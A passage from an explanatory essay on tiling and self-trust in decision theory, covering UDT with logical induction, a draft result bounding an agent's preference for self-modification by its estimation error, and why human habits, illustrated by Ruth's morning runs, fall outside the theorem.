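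Logical induction seems a natural replacement, because a logical inductor is uncertain about the results of its later calculations and learns to estimate them. But UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation by then. Demski and Martín Soto found extra conditions under which a version of UDT can work with logical induction. Demski and colleagues describe that version as "not a very good one", and it didn't lead to a theorem about trust.

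An unreviewed draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the troublesome assumption by letting the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. It claims to prove that the agent then prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the example, Ruth expected 7 where the assumption required 10, so ε is 3, and she preferred the pill by only 1. The draft also claims that if an agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error shrinks towards zero, and so does its average preference for self-modification.

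An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it never stops making errors. If it makes an error of 1 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its average error is 0.1 after a hundred rounds and 0.01 after ten thousand. A single irreversible modification on a round with an error could do lasting damage.

In one version, the draft also requires that the probability of each response in one situation not depend on what the agent does in the other. A second version drops this condition but guarantees trust only within a limited set of arrangements, which may not include the best one. In a third, the agent commits to trying every combination of acts from time to time, forever, though less and less often. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because the fairness assumption lets it learn the pill's value from evenings when it took the dummy and ran the next morning. An agent that makes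 its choice only once can't use this method. In all three versions, a modification changes only one response, and the draft lists relaxing this restriction as an open question.

### Why habits don't fit the theorem

Neither work discusses habits, so the following comparison goes beyond both. Ruth has no pill, and a morning run makes the next run only somewhat more likely while also affecting many other things.

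The difference between certainty and likelihood may be the easier one to deal with. Suppose each of Ruth's runs has a 5 per cent chance of acting like the pill for the next morning and a 95 per cent chance of acting like the dummy. If the theorem's assumptions hold, neither the pill nor the dummy is worth more to her than her best ordinary act, so a lottery between them isn't either. A self-trusting agent should therefore be no more tempted by an unreliable modification than by a reliable one.

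A habit also affects many responses at once. Suppose that over a month a habit would make Ruth run on 20 ordinary mornings, gaining 2 each time, and on 2 mornings when her knee is sore, losing 15 each time. The habit is worth 40 − 30 = 10 more than staying in bed all month, but 30 less than deciding well each morning, which would be worth 40. Its value therefore depends on what she would do without it. An agent that trusted its later choices would leave them open, but Ruth wants the habit because she doesn't expect to decide well at six. The theorem doesn't apply to a change like this, even for an agent that expects to decide well, because it covers changes to only one response at a time.

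It also does not cover a chain of changes, such as when Monday's run makes Tuesday's more likely and Tuesday's run then strengthens the habit. Limited Self-Modification rules out such chains because it does not allow one modification to bring about another.

A less obvious difference concerns fairness. Each of Ruth's early runs makes the next one easier. Suppose one possible Monday run has this effect, while another looks the same from outside but leaves her unchanged. If she runs on Tuesday in both cases, her outward behaviour is identical, and Fine-Grained Fairness requires the two Monday runs to be worth the same. But Tuesday's run takes less effort if Monday's changed her. An agent could therefore trust its later self entirely and still want the habit, just to save effort.

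Finally, Ruth's existing habits conflict with Knowledge of Decision Procedure. When she turns over in bed on a wet morning, she isn't applying any rule for choosing the best act, so she can't be certain in advance that she will apply one. Her new habit, if it succeeds, will also replace deliberation. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for trust but not necessary, so its failure to apply doesn't prove that she should want to change, only that she can't use the theorem as a reason not to.

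Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems will allow much broader modifications, though not every modification. They argue that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it will not have seen all the consequences. They count a change as permanent if it alters infinitely many responses, directly or through an endless chain. A habit that Ruth can drop isn't permanent. She can run for two months, stop for two weeks and compare how she feels, although a worn knee would not recover just because she stopped. She will also learn more from the comparison about the first two months than about the tenth year.
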